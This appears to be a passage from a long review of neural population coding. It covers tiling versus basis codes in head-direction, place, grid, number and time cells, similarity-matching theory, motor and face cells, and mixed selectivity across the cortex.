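As H grows without limit, J approaches 1/σ₁², the most that the noisy stimulus allows. With both noise levels at 0.01, J is about 6,200 at α = 4 and 10,000 at α = 3 or below. A code that crosses the smoothness limit therefore loses no information, because an observer can rely on the low-frequency coordinates, which remain intact. They argue that such a code is ruled out by its energy use. Lower exponents require more activity, so subtracting a small penalty for activity makes performance peak at exactly α = 1 + 2/d. Almost any penalty that rises with activity gives the same peak, since the information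 is flat below the limit and falls above it. The agreement with the measured exponent is thus little evidence of which penalty matters to the brain.

Nassar and colleagues tested the robustness conjecture in artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They penalised a hidden layer of 2,000 units for departing from a 1/n spectrum, which made the network more robust to adversarial changes (small alterations to an image chosen to cause errors). In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, flattening the middle layer's spectrum reduced robustness, and imposing a 1/n spectrum on only the last layer didn't restore it.

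Later recordings give conflicting estimates of the spectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 scenes, and detected a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. However, each measurement in such a scan pools many neurons, and a frontal region with a much weaker signal had a spectrum of similar shape. The most direct challenge comes from *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), which developed better estimators for recordings with more neurons than trials. It found that in mouse V1 the later axes lose variance faster than 1/n, so the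 code is substantially lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues had argued. For the mouse, this is now the better-supported account. Because rotation preserves the spectrum, either result is compatible with narrow or broad tuning in single neurons.

### Head direction

A head-direction cell fires fastest when an animal faces one direction, wherever the animal is, and returns to its baseline rate as the head turns away. According to *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, researchers first reported these cells in rodents and later in monkeys and bats. Jeffrey Taube and colleagues described them in rats in 1990 and found that a typical cell had a triangular tuning curve and fired above its baseline over a range of roughly 90°. If a population had such curves evenly spaced around the circle, the best two axes would capture only 42% of its variance,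 and capturing more than 90% would take seven axes. Head direction is therefore a much clearer case of tiling than orientation.

*Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples* recorded 2,016 neurons in the anterior thalamus of mice and classed 161 as head-direction cells. The joint activity of these cells formed a ring when analyzed with Isomap, a method that flattens curved data while preserving distances along it. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* checked the shape more formally in recordings from the thalamus and the postsubiculum, a cortical area that also contains head-direction cells. The activity was one-dimensional and formed a single connected piece with one hole, both while the mice were awake and during REM sleep.

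An experimenter can recover the tuning curves from the ring alone. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* treated each response's angular position on the ring as a "virtual" head direction, without using behavioural data. Tuning curves plotted against this angle matched those plotted against the real head direction. In REM sleep the virtual direction drifts while the head is still, so something other than current sensory input must keep the activity on a ring.

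The usual explanation is an attractor network, in which connections between the cells sustain a single bump of activity and signals about the animal's movement move the bump around the ring. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, derive two requirements for such a circuit, that activity that strays from the ring should quickly return to it and that equal head turns should move the activity equal distances along it. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that brains build and use low-dimensional attractors. Cosine-tuned cells would also produce a ring, so the evidence for tiling comes from the narrow tuning curves.

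### Place cells and grid cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus in 1971. Each cell fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and together the fields cover the floor. Interpretability researchers later compared some features of language models to these cells. But a place cell's preferred location can change. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, summarise experiments in which moving an animal to a different arena rearranged the fields so thoroughly that the maps of the two arenas were uncorrelated. Stretching an arena can stretch the fields, and adding a wall can give a cell a second field, as far from the new wall as the first field was from the original one.

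Most of these experiments used small arenas, where a cell with one compact field is easy to find. Tamir Eliav and colleagues (2021) recorded from the hippocampus of bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel and found that individual cells had several fields. The fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length, and those of a single cell could differ 20-fold. Their decoding analysis showed that such a code can represent a very large space more precisely than cells with one field each. A cell with several fields is not enough to identify which one the animal is in, but the population is, because each location activates a different combination of cells. This code is more like the many-peaked one that Blanco Malerba and colleagues analysed than a set of evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves.

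Grid cells are even harder to classify. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described them in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Each grid cell fires at many locations, arranged in a triangular lattice across the floor. An idealised grid cell's response is a sum of three cosine waves that cross the floor in directions 60° apart. Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in a module share the same lattice spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another. A shifted cosine is a weighted sum of the unshifted cosine and sine, so every idealised cell in a module is a weighted sum of the same six coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each wave.

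By that definition a module is a basis code, but its cells also have compact firing fields that together cover every position within one lattice period, as in a tiling code. Real grid cells also have sharper fields than three cosines produce, so their tuning curves contain higher frequencies. The module's responses form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because moving one period along either axis of the lattice returns the population to the same pattern of activity. Richard Gardner and colleagues found this torus in recordings from rats in 2022.

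A module cannot distinguish positions one period apart, so the animal needs several modules with different spacings. On a line, for example, modules with periods of 30 cm and 42 cm repeat their joint response only every 210 cm.

### Number

For some variables, researchers report both narrowly tuned units and units whose response changes steadily. Andreas Nieder and colleagues reported in 2002 that neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex each respond most to a particular number of items, from one to five. Jamie Roitman and colleagues (2007) found that some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex, fired steadily more as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32, while others fired steadily less.

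A later experiment shows how easily a peak in a neuron's tuning can be confused with a steady rise or fall. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) recorded 691 prefrontal neurons while two monkeys judged whether two displays contained the same number of dots. They found 115 neurons selective for number at the first display and 83 at the second, although many were also selective for the order or the decision. Of 51 neurons selective for number in both displays, 31 preferred the same number each time. But because the displays contained only 1, 3 or 9 dots, only a preference for 3 requires a peak, while a neuron that prefers 1 or 9 might have a peak there or might change its firing steadily across the range.

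Steadily rising units can also serve as the input to tuned ones. Suppose a rising unit responds to n items with n²/(n² + h²), where h is the number at which it reaches half its maximum. Subtracting a unit with h = 8 from a unit with h = 2 gives a response that peaks at four items:

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit, h = 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
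| Rising unit, h = 8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The resulting curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Nieder and Earl Miller found in 2003 that the curves of number-tuned neurons are also close to symmetrical on that scale. The subtraction produces a peak only because the two rising units level off at different numbers. If every unit's response were a straight line, any weighted sum of them would also be a straight line, with no peak.

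### Elapsed time

Christopher MacDonald and colleagues (2011) recorded hippocampal neurons while rats waited ten seconds between an object and an odour. Different neurons, called time cells, fired at successive moments of the delay, together covering it much as place cells cover a floor. Viswanathan and colleagues found a comparable sequence in the prefrontal cortex, where different neurons carried the most information about a number or a decision at different moments in a trial. Sorting noisy neurons by when they peak always produces an apparent sequence, so the researchers took the order from half the trials and confirmed it in the other half.

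Other neurons change their firing gradually. Albert Tsao and colleagues (2018) found neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rats whose firing ramped or decayed over periods from seconds to minutes. Ian Bright and colleagues (2020) found monkey entorhinal neurons that responded soon after an image appeared and then returned to baseline, some quickly and others slowly.

Karthik Shankar and Marc Howard proposed in 2012 how the two kinds of response could be related. An event excites a set of units that then decay at different rates. After a time τ, a unit with decay rate s has the response e^(−sτ). If f(t − τ) is what happened a time τ ago, the unit's response to the whole past is

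F(s) = ∫f(t − τ)e^(−sτ)dτ,

with the integral running over all past times. This is the Laplace transform of the past, a standard mathematical operation, and each unit holds its value for one s. A second population approximately inverts the transform with a formula due to Emil Post, which takes the kth derivative of F with respect to s and multiplies it by (−1)ᵏsᵏ⁺¹/k!. For a single event, the result is

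sᵏ⁺¹τᵏe^(−sτ)/k!,

which rises from zero, peaks at τ = k/s and falls again, as a time cell's response does. With k = 4, a unit with s = 2 per second peaks after 2 seconds and a unit with s = 0.5 peaks after 8. The later curve is four times as wide.

A circuit can approximate the derivatives by subtracting the responses of units with similar decay rates, so each time cell would be a weighted sum of decaying cells. But the subtraction amplifies noise. One second after an event, units with s = 1 and s = 1.1 have responses of 0.368 and 0.333. Dividing the change in response by 0.1 gives an estimated slope of −0.35. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14. Narrower time cells require higher derivatives, which amplify noise more, so the decaying cells have to be more precise.

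The anatomy fits the proposal, since the decaying cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which projects to the hippocampus. Recordings also show that later time cells have wider curves, but other mechanisms also predict some widening. If each neuron in a chain triggered the next with an independent timing error, widths would grow with the square root of elapsed time, so a curve peaking at 8 seconds would be only twice as wide as one peaking at 2. A stronger test would be to change the decay rates and see whether the time cells' peaks move by the predicted amounts.

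### Why tiling might arise

Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues (2018) offered a mathematical reason why neurons might develop localised tuning, which two of them restate in Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*. They start from the goal of preserving similarity. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is their dot product x·x′, the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the network should give them outputs y and y′ with the same dot product. It therefore minimises

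Σ(x·x′ − y·y′)²

over all pairs of inputs. If the network has fewer outputs than inputs, the best solution is to keep the input's main principal axes. But rotating all the outputs leaves every dot product unchanged, so this goal does not favour any particular tuning of single units.

Firing rates cannot be negative, and adding this constraint removes much of the freedom to rotate. The dot product of two non-negative responses is zero only if no unit is active in both. A non-negative network therefore has to represent very different inputs with separate sets of units. To make the analysis easier, Sengupta and colleagues used a simpler goal with a preset similarity threshold α (unrelated to the power-law exponent above). The network minimises

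Σ(α − x·x′)y·y′,

with every output non-negative and no response longer than 1. If two inputs are less similar than α, the term in brackets is positive, and the network does best by making y·y′ zero. If they are more similar than α, the term is negative, and the network does best by making y and y′ identical. For inputs in well-separated clusters, the solution is to give each cluster its own unit.

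On a circle, these demands conflict. Each direction is similar to its neighbours, which are similar to theirs, and the chain eventually reaches directions that must have separate representations. The best compromise is a set of overlapping, localised curves. At the optimum, each unit's response is proportional to

[w·x − αb]₊,

where w is the sum of all inputs weighted by the unit's response to each, b is the unit's total response, and the subscript means that negative values become zero. For inputs (cos θ, sin θ), w·x is a cosine centred on the unit's preferred direction. The threshold lowers this cosine, and the part below zero disappears, which leaves a single bump.

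The width of the bump depends on α. Substituting the curve back into the formula shows that it reaches zero 90° from its peak when α is 0, 60° when α is 0.45, and 30° when α is 0.84. At α = 0, the curves are cosines cut off at zero, like those of the cricket's wind-sensitive neurons, and the best two axes hold 84% of the population's variance. At α = 0.84, they hold only 30%. Non-negativity explains why each unit has a single bump, but the threshold determines whether the bumps are narrow enough to form a clear tiling code.

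Pehlevan and Chklovskii report that the result is proved for a circle, a sphere and the set of rotations in three dimensions, where symmetry makes the problem tractable. The proof assumes an unlimited number of units. For other shapes, the evidence comes from simulations. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) trained 100 units on photographs of a shoe turned in 5° steps, and the units came to respond to different ranges of angles. In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), units tiled two spiral arcs, and no unit's field spread from one arc to the other. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) extended the approach to a network that learns from one input at a time, and obtained localised fields on several shapes, including a ring with unevenly spaced samples.

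The main gap in the theory is that non-negativity alone cannot explain why some populations tile a variable and others do not, since neurons with broad or steadily rising tuning also have non-negative firing rates. The theory also assumes that similar values of the variable already produce similar inputs. This is reasonable for photographs of a turning shoe, but a head-direction circuit has to compute direction partly by adding up the animal's turns.

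The theory also doesn't account for grid cells. Pettersen and colleagues trained a network with non-negative units to track its position from its velocity, with a penalty on activity. Its output units developed compact, place-like fields, and the units that fed them responded near walls, but no grid cells appeared. The method used to read position from the network probably contributed to their absence. Pettersen and colleagues assigned each output unit a single centre, the average of the locations where it was active, and estimated position from the centres of the active units. A grid-like unit is active all over the arena, so its centre would fall near the middle and be of little use for estimating position.

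Localised units can also arise without a similarity-preserving goal. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which inputs are neighbours, developed two groups of hidden units. One group had localised receptive fields, which tiled the input once there were about as many hidden units as inputs. The other had oscillating fields that spread across the input. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) analysed how a single nonlinear unit learns and traced localisation to higher-order statistics of the input, meaning patterns that correlations between pairs of inputs do not capture. On that account, whether a unit becomes localised depends on its training data, even when training does not explicitly reward sparse or independent responses.

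## Where brains use broad or mixed responses

The direction of a reach is a single angle, so the motor cortex could tile it, as head-direction cells tile the direction of the head. Georgopoulos and colleagues found much broader tuning in 1982. They trained monkeys to move a handle from a central point towards one of eight targets, spaced 45° apart on a circle, and recorded single neurons in the motor cortex. Of 323 neurons that were active in the task, 241 varied their firing smoothly with direction. About three-quarters of those fitted the formula

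b + c cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average rate and c is the size of the variation. Neurons that fired for only one of the eight directions were rare.

### Reading and producing a reach

The population vector recovers the direction of a reach from such neurons. Each neuron contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate minus b. If N neurons have evenly spaced preferred directions and the same c, the arrows add up to (cN/2)(cos θ, sin θ), which points in the direction of the reach. Uneven preferences distort the result. If twice as many neurons prefer 0° and 180° as prefer 90° and 270°, a reach at 45° gives a summed arrow at 27°. A linear readout with fitted weights removes this error, because the neurons' responses still contain both cos θ and sin θ.

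Eight directions are too few to show the exact shape of a tuning curve. When Amirikian and Georgopoulos (2000) tested 20 directions, many curves were narrower than a cosine. Narrower curves can still produce a mostly two-dimensional code. If neurons had Gaussian tuning curves that fell to half their peak 60° from the preferred direction, two axes would still capture 91% of the population's variance.

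Emanuel Todorov (2002) argued that cosine tuning suits the control of force because the random error in a muscle's force grows in proportion to the force, so spreading the force among several muscles reduces the total error. Suppose eight units each pull in their own direction, 45° apart, with activity aᵢ. The average squared error is proportional to Σaᵢ². For a given total force, this sum is smallest when each aᵢ is proportional to cos(θ − θᵢ), cut off at zero because muscles cannot push. To produce a force of 1 towards 0°, the unit that pulls in that direction should have an activity of 0.5 and its two neighbours 0.35 each. The squares add up to 0.5, compared with 1 if a single unit produced all the force. The argument is strongest for neurons close to the muscles and would not apply to head-direction cells, which do not produce force.

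### Face cells

Faces vary in far more ways than reaches do. With two preferred values along each of 50 dimensions, a tiling code would need 2⁵⁰ units, or about a million billion. Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) tested whether the brain uses a basis code for faces instead. They described each face as a point in a 50-dimensional space, with 25 dimensions for its shape and 25 for its appearance once the shape was standardised. They showed monkeys 2,000 computer-generated faces and recorded about 200 neurons in face patches, areas of the temporal cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects.

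Chang and Tsao proposed an "axis" model of face cells, in which a cell's response to a face x is b + w·x. The response depends only on how far the face lies along one direction, w, in face space. Many researchers had instead assumed an "exemplar" model, in which a cell is tuned to a particular face and responds less as faces become more different from it.

The models make different predictions for faces that vary at right angles to w. An exemplar cell should respond less as a face moves away from the preferred one in any direction, while an axis cell should respond the same. Chang and Tsao estimated w for each cell by averaging the faces it had responded to, weighted by the number of spikes. Responses rose steadily along this axis. In the most anterior patch they studied, responses were nearly flat along the perpendicular directions. They also constructed faces that looked very different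 to a human observer but projected to the same point on a cell's axis, and the cell responded to them almost identically. A linear readout of the population accurately reconstructed the faces the monkeys had seen.

An exemplar model can imitate these results if the preferred face is far away. Let the preferred face lie at distance L from the average face. A face that is a units from the average towards the preferred face, and b units to the side, is at distance

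√((L − a)² + b²) ≈ L − a + b²/2L

from the preferred face when L is large. With L = 2, moving one unit sideways from the average face increases the distance by 0.24, but with L = 20 it increases it by only 0.025. Moving one unit towards the preferred face changes the distance by 1 in both cases. Chang and Tsao's results therefore rule out a preferred face within the range of realistic faces. A cell that "prefers" a face far outside that range is an axis cell for practical purposes.

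This code has many more dimensions than the code for reaches, but far fewer than the number of neurons that could take part. Each cell has linear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response is a weighted sum of many features. An experimenter who tested such a cell with photographs of 20 people would find that it responded most to one of them, and might mistake it for a detector of that person.

### One decision variable behind many response patterns

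Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, respond in very different ways while an animal makes a decision. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) explains this variety with a single hidden variable. The study analysed recordings from monkeys judging the main colour of a checkerboard. Firing rates averaged over trials depended on the monkey's choice and the difficulty of the stimulus, but the pattern differed from neuron to neuron.

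Musacchio (2025), in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses*, describes the model they fitted. A decision variable x changes during each trial according to

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t),

where Φ is a landscape whose valleys attract x, ξ is random noise, and D sets the size of the random movements. Each neuron fires randomly at a rate fᵢ(x), which is its tuning curve for the decision variable. The fitting procedure estimates the landscape, the path of x on each trial and all the tuning curves together.

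Suppose x rises from 0 to 1 during a decision. A neuron with a rate of 10 + 20x climbs from 10 to 30 spikes per second, and one with a rate of 30 − 20x falls from 30 to 10. A third, with a rate of 10 + 80x(1 − x), rises from 10 to 30 and returns to 10. An experimenter who looked only at rates over time might sort these neurons into three functional types, although they all depend on the same variable. In activity space, the three responses trace a curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. The third neuron's nonlinear tuning bends the curve, so it spans two dimensions of that space.

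The same data thus support descriptions in terms of both tuning curves and a low-dimensional population. Genkin and colleagues found that the inferred variable predicted the monkeys' choices. This is better evidence than the fit alone, because the model assumes a single variable. In other tasks, animals have to combine several variables, and a single curve will not be enough.

### What nonlinear mixing adds

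A linear readout of linearly mixed units cannot detect when exactly one of two binary variables is 1, but adding a unit with the response xy makes this possible, as the background section showed. With two variables the gain is small, because linear mixing already allows 14 of the 16 ways of sorting the four conditions into two classes. The gain grows very quickly with more variables. The table counts the ways of sorting the conditions that a readout can produce by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold.

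| Binary variables | Conditions | Classifications possible with linear mixing | Possible with full nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 104 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,882 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 94,572 | 4,294,967,296 |

"Full" mixing means that the population's responses vary along as many axes as the number of conditions allows. For three binary variables x, y and z, units with the responses xy, xz, yz and xyz add four axes to the original three. The eight conditions then occupy seven dimensions, and no condition lies in the flat space that contains the other seven. A weighted sum plus a constant can therefore give each condition any value, including every possible pattern of zeros and ones. Units that apply a threshold to many different random sums of the variables have the same effect, without computing exact products.

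The main argument for nonlinear mixed selectivity is that an animal could learn a new task by changing only the weights of a readout, not the population it reads from. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for evidence of this selectivity in 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. Monkeys saw two objects in sequence, chosen from a set of four. In one version of the task they judged whether a second sequence matched, and in the other they picked out the two objects in the right order by looking at them. The 12 possible sequences and two versions made 24 conditions, which a readout could in principle sort into two classes in about 16.8 million (2²⁴) ways.

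Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these classifications a linear readout could perform, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension. With enough neurons, the dimension came close to its maximum of 24. They also altered the data so that no neuron had an average preference for either value of a variable, such as the version of the task, leaving only the neurons' responses to combinations of variables. A linear readout could still identify the variable's value from the population.

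The dimension of the responses fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the version that required them to recall the order. A linear readout could still identify the objects on those trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. Instead, the nonlinear mixing had collapsed. High dimension was therefore correlated with correct performance, but may not have caused it. A lapse of attention could both weaken the nonlinear responses and cause the error.

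### Flexibility together with generalisation

Extra dimensions can also harm generalisation (see the background section). An animal that learns to recognise danger in one room should be able to recognise it in the next.

A small example shows how far the two goals conflict. The four combinations of x and y lie at the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, ε), (0, 1, ε) and (1, 1, 0) in activity space, where the third axis is ε if exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each axis has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A readout of x is trained only on the conditions where y is 0, then tested on those where y is 1.

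| ε | Accuracy at telling whether exactly one variable is 1 | Accuracy for x in the untrained conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% at best | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 93% | over 99% |
| 1 | over 99% | 50% |

At ε = 0, the points form a flat square. At ε = 1, all four are equally far apart, and training on one pair doesn't help with the other. At ε = 0.3, the square is slightly bent and does well at both generalisation and classification. The main axes support generalisation, and the bend makes the remaining classification possible.

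Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020) found this kind of geometry in monkeys. For each of four images, the monkeys learned how to respond and whether a correct response would bring a reward. From time to time, all of these rules switched without warning to a second set. The monkeys therefore had to keep track of which set was in force, a hidden variable that Bernardi and colleagues call the context. Four images and two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways.

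In the hippocampus and two parts of the frontal cortex, a readout trained to identify the context from some of the conditions also worked on conditions left out of its training. Bernardi and colleagues treat such generalisation as the mark of an abstract representation. Yet linear readouts could also separate the conditions according to most of the 35 divisions, including many with no meaning in the task, so the responses were also high-dimensional.

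### A survey of the mouse cortex

Experiments on a few areas in a few animals do not show how common such mixing is. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026 under the title *Rarely categorical and highly separable*.

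In the task, a pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The pattern appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, then mostly on the other. Posani and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a model that used eight variables: the current block, the pattern's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, one for how strongly it responded to each variable.

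They then asked whether the profiles within a region form separate groups, which they call a categorical code. This property is distinct from the dimension of the population's responses, and a code can combine them in four ways:

| | Few dimensions | Many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons form groups | One group for x and another for y | Many groups, each with its own combination of variables |
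| Neurons do not form groups | Cosine tuning with evenly spread preferred directions | Random nonlinear mixing |

The researchers used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into clusters, to look for groups of neurons. They scored the result by comparing how close each neuron was to its own cluster and to the nearest neuron outside it. Because k-means will find clusters in any cloud of points, particularly a stretched one, this score alone is weak evidence of real groups. They therefore drew artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real data, ran the same procedure on them many times, and measured how far the real score exceeded the artificial ones.

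Only three regions passed the test: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering weakened from the sensory to the cognitive end of the cortical hierarchy, with a rank correlation of −0.63. Even in the visual cortex, the clusters did not correspond to one variable each. The variables that contributed most were block, whisker movement, contrast and choice.

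When the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had failed the test, they found clusters in the cortex as a whole and in two of the four larger modules they examined, but not in the prefrontal module. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear blocs from a distance but a mixture of opinions up close.

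The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The test needed at least 50 neurons per region that the model could predict reasonably well, which left about 20 of the 43 regions. A given degree of clustering is harder to detect with fewer neurons, so a region where the test found no clusters may still have them. The model also explained only 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on average, so neurons could differ in ways that the eight variables do not capture.

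Posani and colleagues also measured the dimension of each region's responses to 16 conditions, made from two values each of side, contrast, block and whisker movement. The participation ratio rose along the hierarchy, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and was lower where clustering was stronger. They derived a formula for the highest ratio that clustered neurons allow,

Mk(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

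where M is the number of conditions, k is the number of clusters and σ is the spread of neurons within a cluster relative to the spread between clusters. With 16 conditions and four tight clusters (σ = 0), the limit is 3.0, because neurons in a cluster are copies of one another and the population behaves like four large neurons. If the neurons vary as much within clusters as between them (σ = 1), the limit rises to 7.8.

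The formula required an estimate of how many conditions each region distinguishes. The researchers merged conditions that a linear classifier could not tell apart, which left between 5 and 16 per region, with more in regions at the cognitive end. The formula then predicted the measured participation ratios well, with a slope of 1.03 between prediction and data. The low dimension of the visual cortex here is consistent with its responses to photographs, which spread over hundreds of axes, because 16 conditions can occupy at most 15 axes.

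*Shattering dimensionality*, the last metric, measures flexibility directly. It is the fraction of ways to split the conditions into two equal groups that a linear classifier can learn. It was above 0.9 in almost every region, sensory or cognitive. The same region can have a low participation ratio, because a readout can also use axes with little variance, as it did in the bent square.

This result is narrower than "always high-dimensional" suggests. Posani and colleagues counted a division as learnable if the classifier was right on at least 65% of trials, where chance was 50%. For each region, they computed the fraction of learnable divisions using only the conditions that region could distinguish. Six conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 10 ways and 16 conditions in 6,435 ways, so two regions that both score 0.9 can support very different numbers of classifications. Regions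 across the cortex are uniform in how fully they separate the conditions they represent.

Another analysis of mice, *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, found a similar gradient within the visual system. Stimulus features were the best predictors of activity for 39.6% of units in V1 but only 21.3% in the anteromedial area, near the top of the visual hierarchy. The share of units affected by both the stimulus and the animal's behaviour rose from 7.7% to 18.6%.

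Mixed responses may also be easier to build. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings but not the analysis, points out that a less structured brain does not need to guide its connections so precisely. On this view, the specialised groups in sensory areas need a special explanation, rather than the mixing. In the same article, Liam Paninski suggests that older experiments found so many specialised neurons because their single electrodes tended to miss quieter neurons with broader responses.

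### Functional types in orbitofrontal cortex

The best evidence against random mixing outside sensory areas comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options. Arno Onken and colleagues (2019) analysed neurons from monkeys that were choosing between different amounts of two juices. They grouped the neurons by the similarity of their responses alone, and separately by the variable that best explained each neuron's responses. The two groupings agreed well enough for them to call the code categorical, with separate sets of neurons representing the value of an individual offer, the value of the chosen juice, and which juice the monkey chose.

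Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in rats. The rats judged mixtures of odours and received different amounts of water for correct choices, so the difficulty and value of the decision varied. A clustering method that made no assumptions about what the neurons represent found distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. The researchers also identified neurons by their connection to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, independently of how the neurons responded. These neurons carried a single decision variable over a long period.

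A difference in statistics is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, since Posani and colleagues based their artificial Gaussian data on Hirokawa's test. They also analysed an orbitofrontal region and found no significant clusters there. Differences between the tasks seem a more likely explanation. The mice received the same reward for every correct response, so there was little chance of detecting neurons specialised for different aspects of value. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple and extensively practised. They cite work on artificial recurrent networks in which complex tasks required separate groups of units but simple tasks did not.

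Training history may matter too. As macaques learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch, activity in their prefrontal cortex changed from high-dimensional and randomly mixed to low-dimensional and selective for the rule. Experiments on the same area could therefore support different accounts depending on when during training researchers recorded.

Groups of neurons can also lack a fixed function. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuma Osako and colleagues trained mice to compare two tones. One cluster of prefrontal neurons held the memory of the first tone until the second arrived, and then held the mouse's planned action. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone. An experimenter who analysed just one of these periods would have given the prefrontal cluster a clear label that was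 wrong for the other period.

These results suggest that neurons in higher cortical areas usually have mixed responses, with exceptions where a task or pathway requires them. They do not support the stronger claim that single neurons there have no interpretable function. Researchers from both sides of the debate are now working together. Khosla's colleagues include Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the mouse survey, and Nancy Kanwisher, known for her work on brain areas specialised for faces.

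### The same signals in different formats

If most of the cortex contains a mixture of all kinds of signals, it is not obvious why the brain has distinct areas. Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026), in *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, propose that areas differ more in how they combine signals than in which signals they contain. In monkeys, they compared the middle temporal area (MT), which is important for seeing motion, with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), which is involved in decisions and the expectation of reward.

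Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction by looking at a point on a surrounding ring. They could choose any point, so their answers could fall between two directions, unlike in a two-button task. They earned more juice for more accurate answers, and colours on the ring marked where the reward would be larger or smaller than usual. Over 27 sessions and 41,106 choices, the monkeys followed the motion but shifted their answers towards the larger rewards.

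The researchers recorded MT and dlPFC at the same time in 15 sessions, for a total of 258 units in MT and 322 in dlPFC. Both areas carried information about motion and reward. The researchers found the axes of activity space along which responses varied most with motion and those along which they varied most with reward, then measured the angle between the two sets. The angle was larger in MT, where the two signals varied along largely separate axes. In dlPFC the axes overlapped, so the same pattern of activity could correspond to different directions of motion under different reward conditions. Much of the activity in dlPFC reflects the monkey's choice, but the difference between the areas remained after the researchers removed that component.

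Recording one neuron at a time could not have revealed this difference. In an earlier version, *Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025), the same researchers simulated neurons tuned to motion, and expected reward scaled each neuron's response by a partly random amount. They drew the random amounts several times from the same distribution. Some draws produced separate axes for motion and reward and others produced overlapping ones, although the single neurons looked alike in both cases. Whether the axes overlapped depended on how the scaling was coordinated across the population.

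To predict how the formats would affect behaviour, the researchers built an artificial recurrent network with two modules. They trained an MT-like module to output the motion and the location of the larger reward separately. A dlPFC-like module received this motion output and the reward locations, and learned to estimate the reward for every possible choice. The network chose the direction with the highest estimate. Activating a unit in the MT-like module moved the choice part of the way towards the unit's preferred direction. Activating a unit in the dlPFC-like module either left the choice matching the motion or switched it to the unit's preferred direction. Every choice was made by picking the highest estimate, so that step alone cannot explain the difference.

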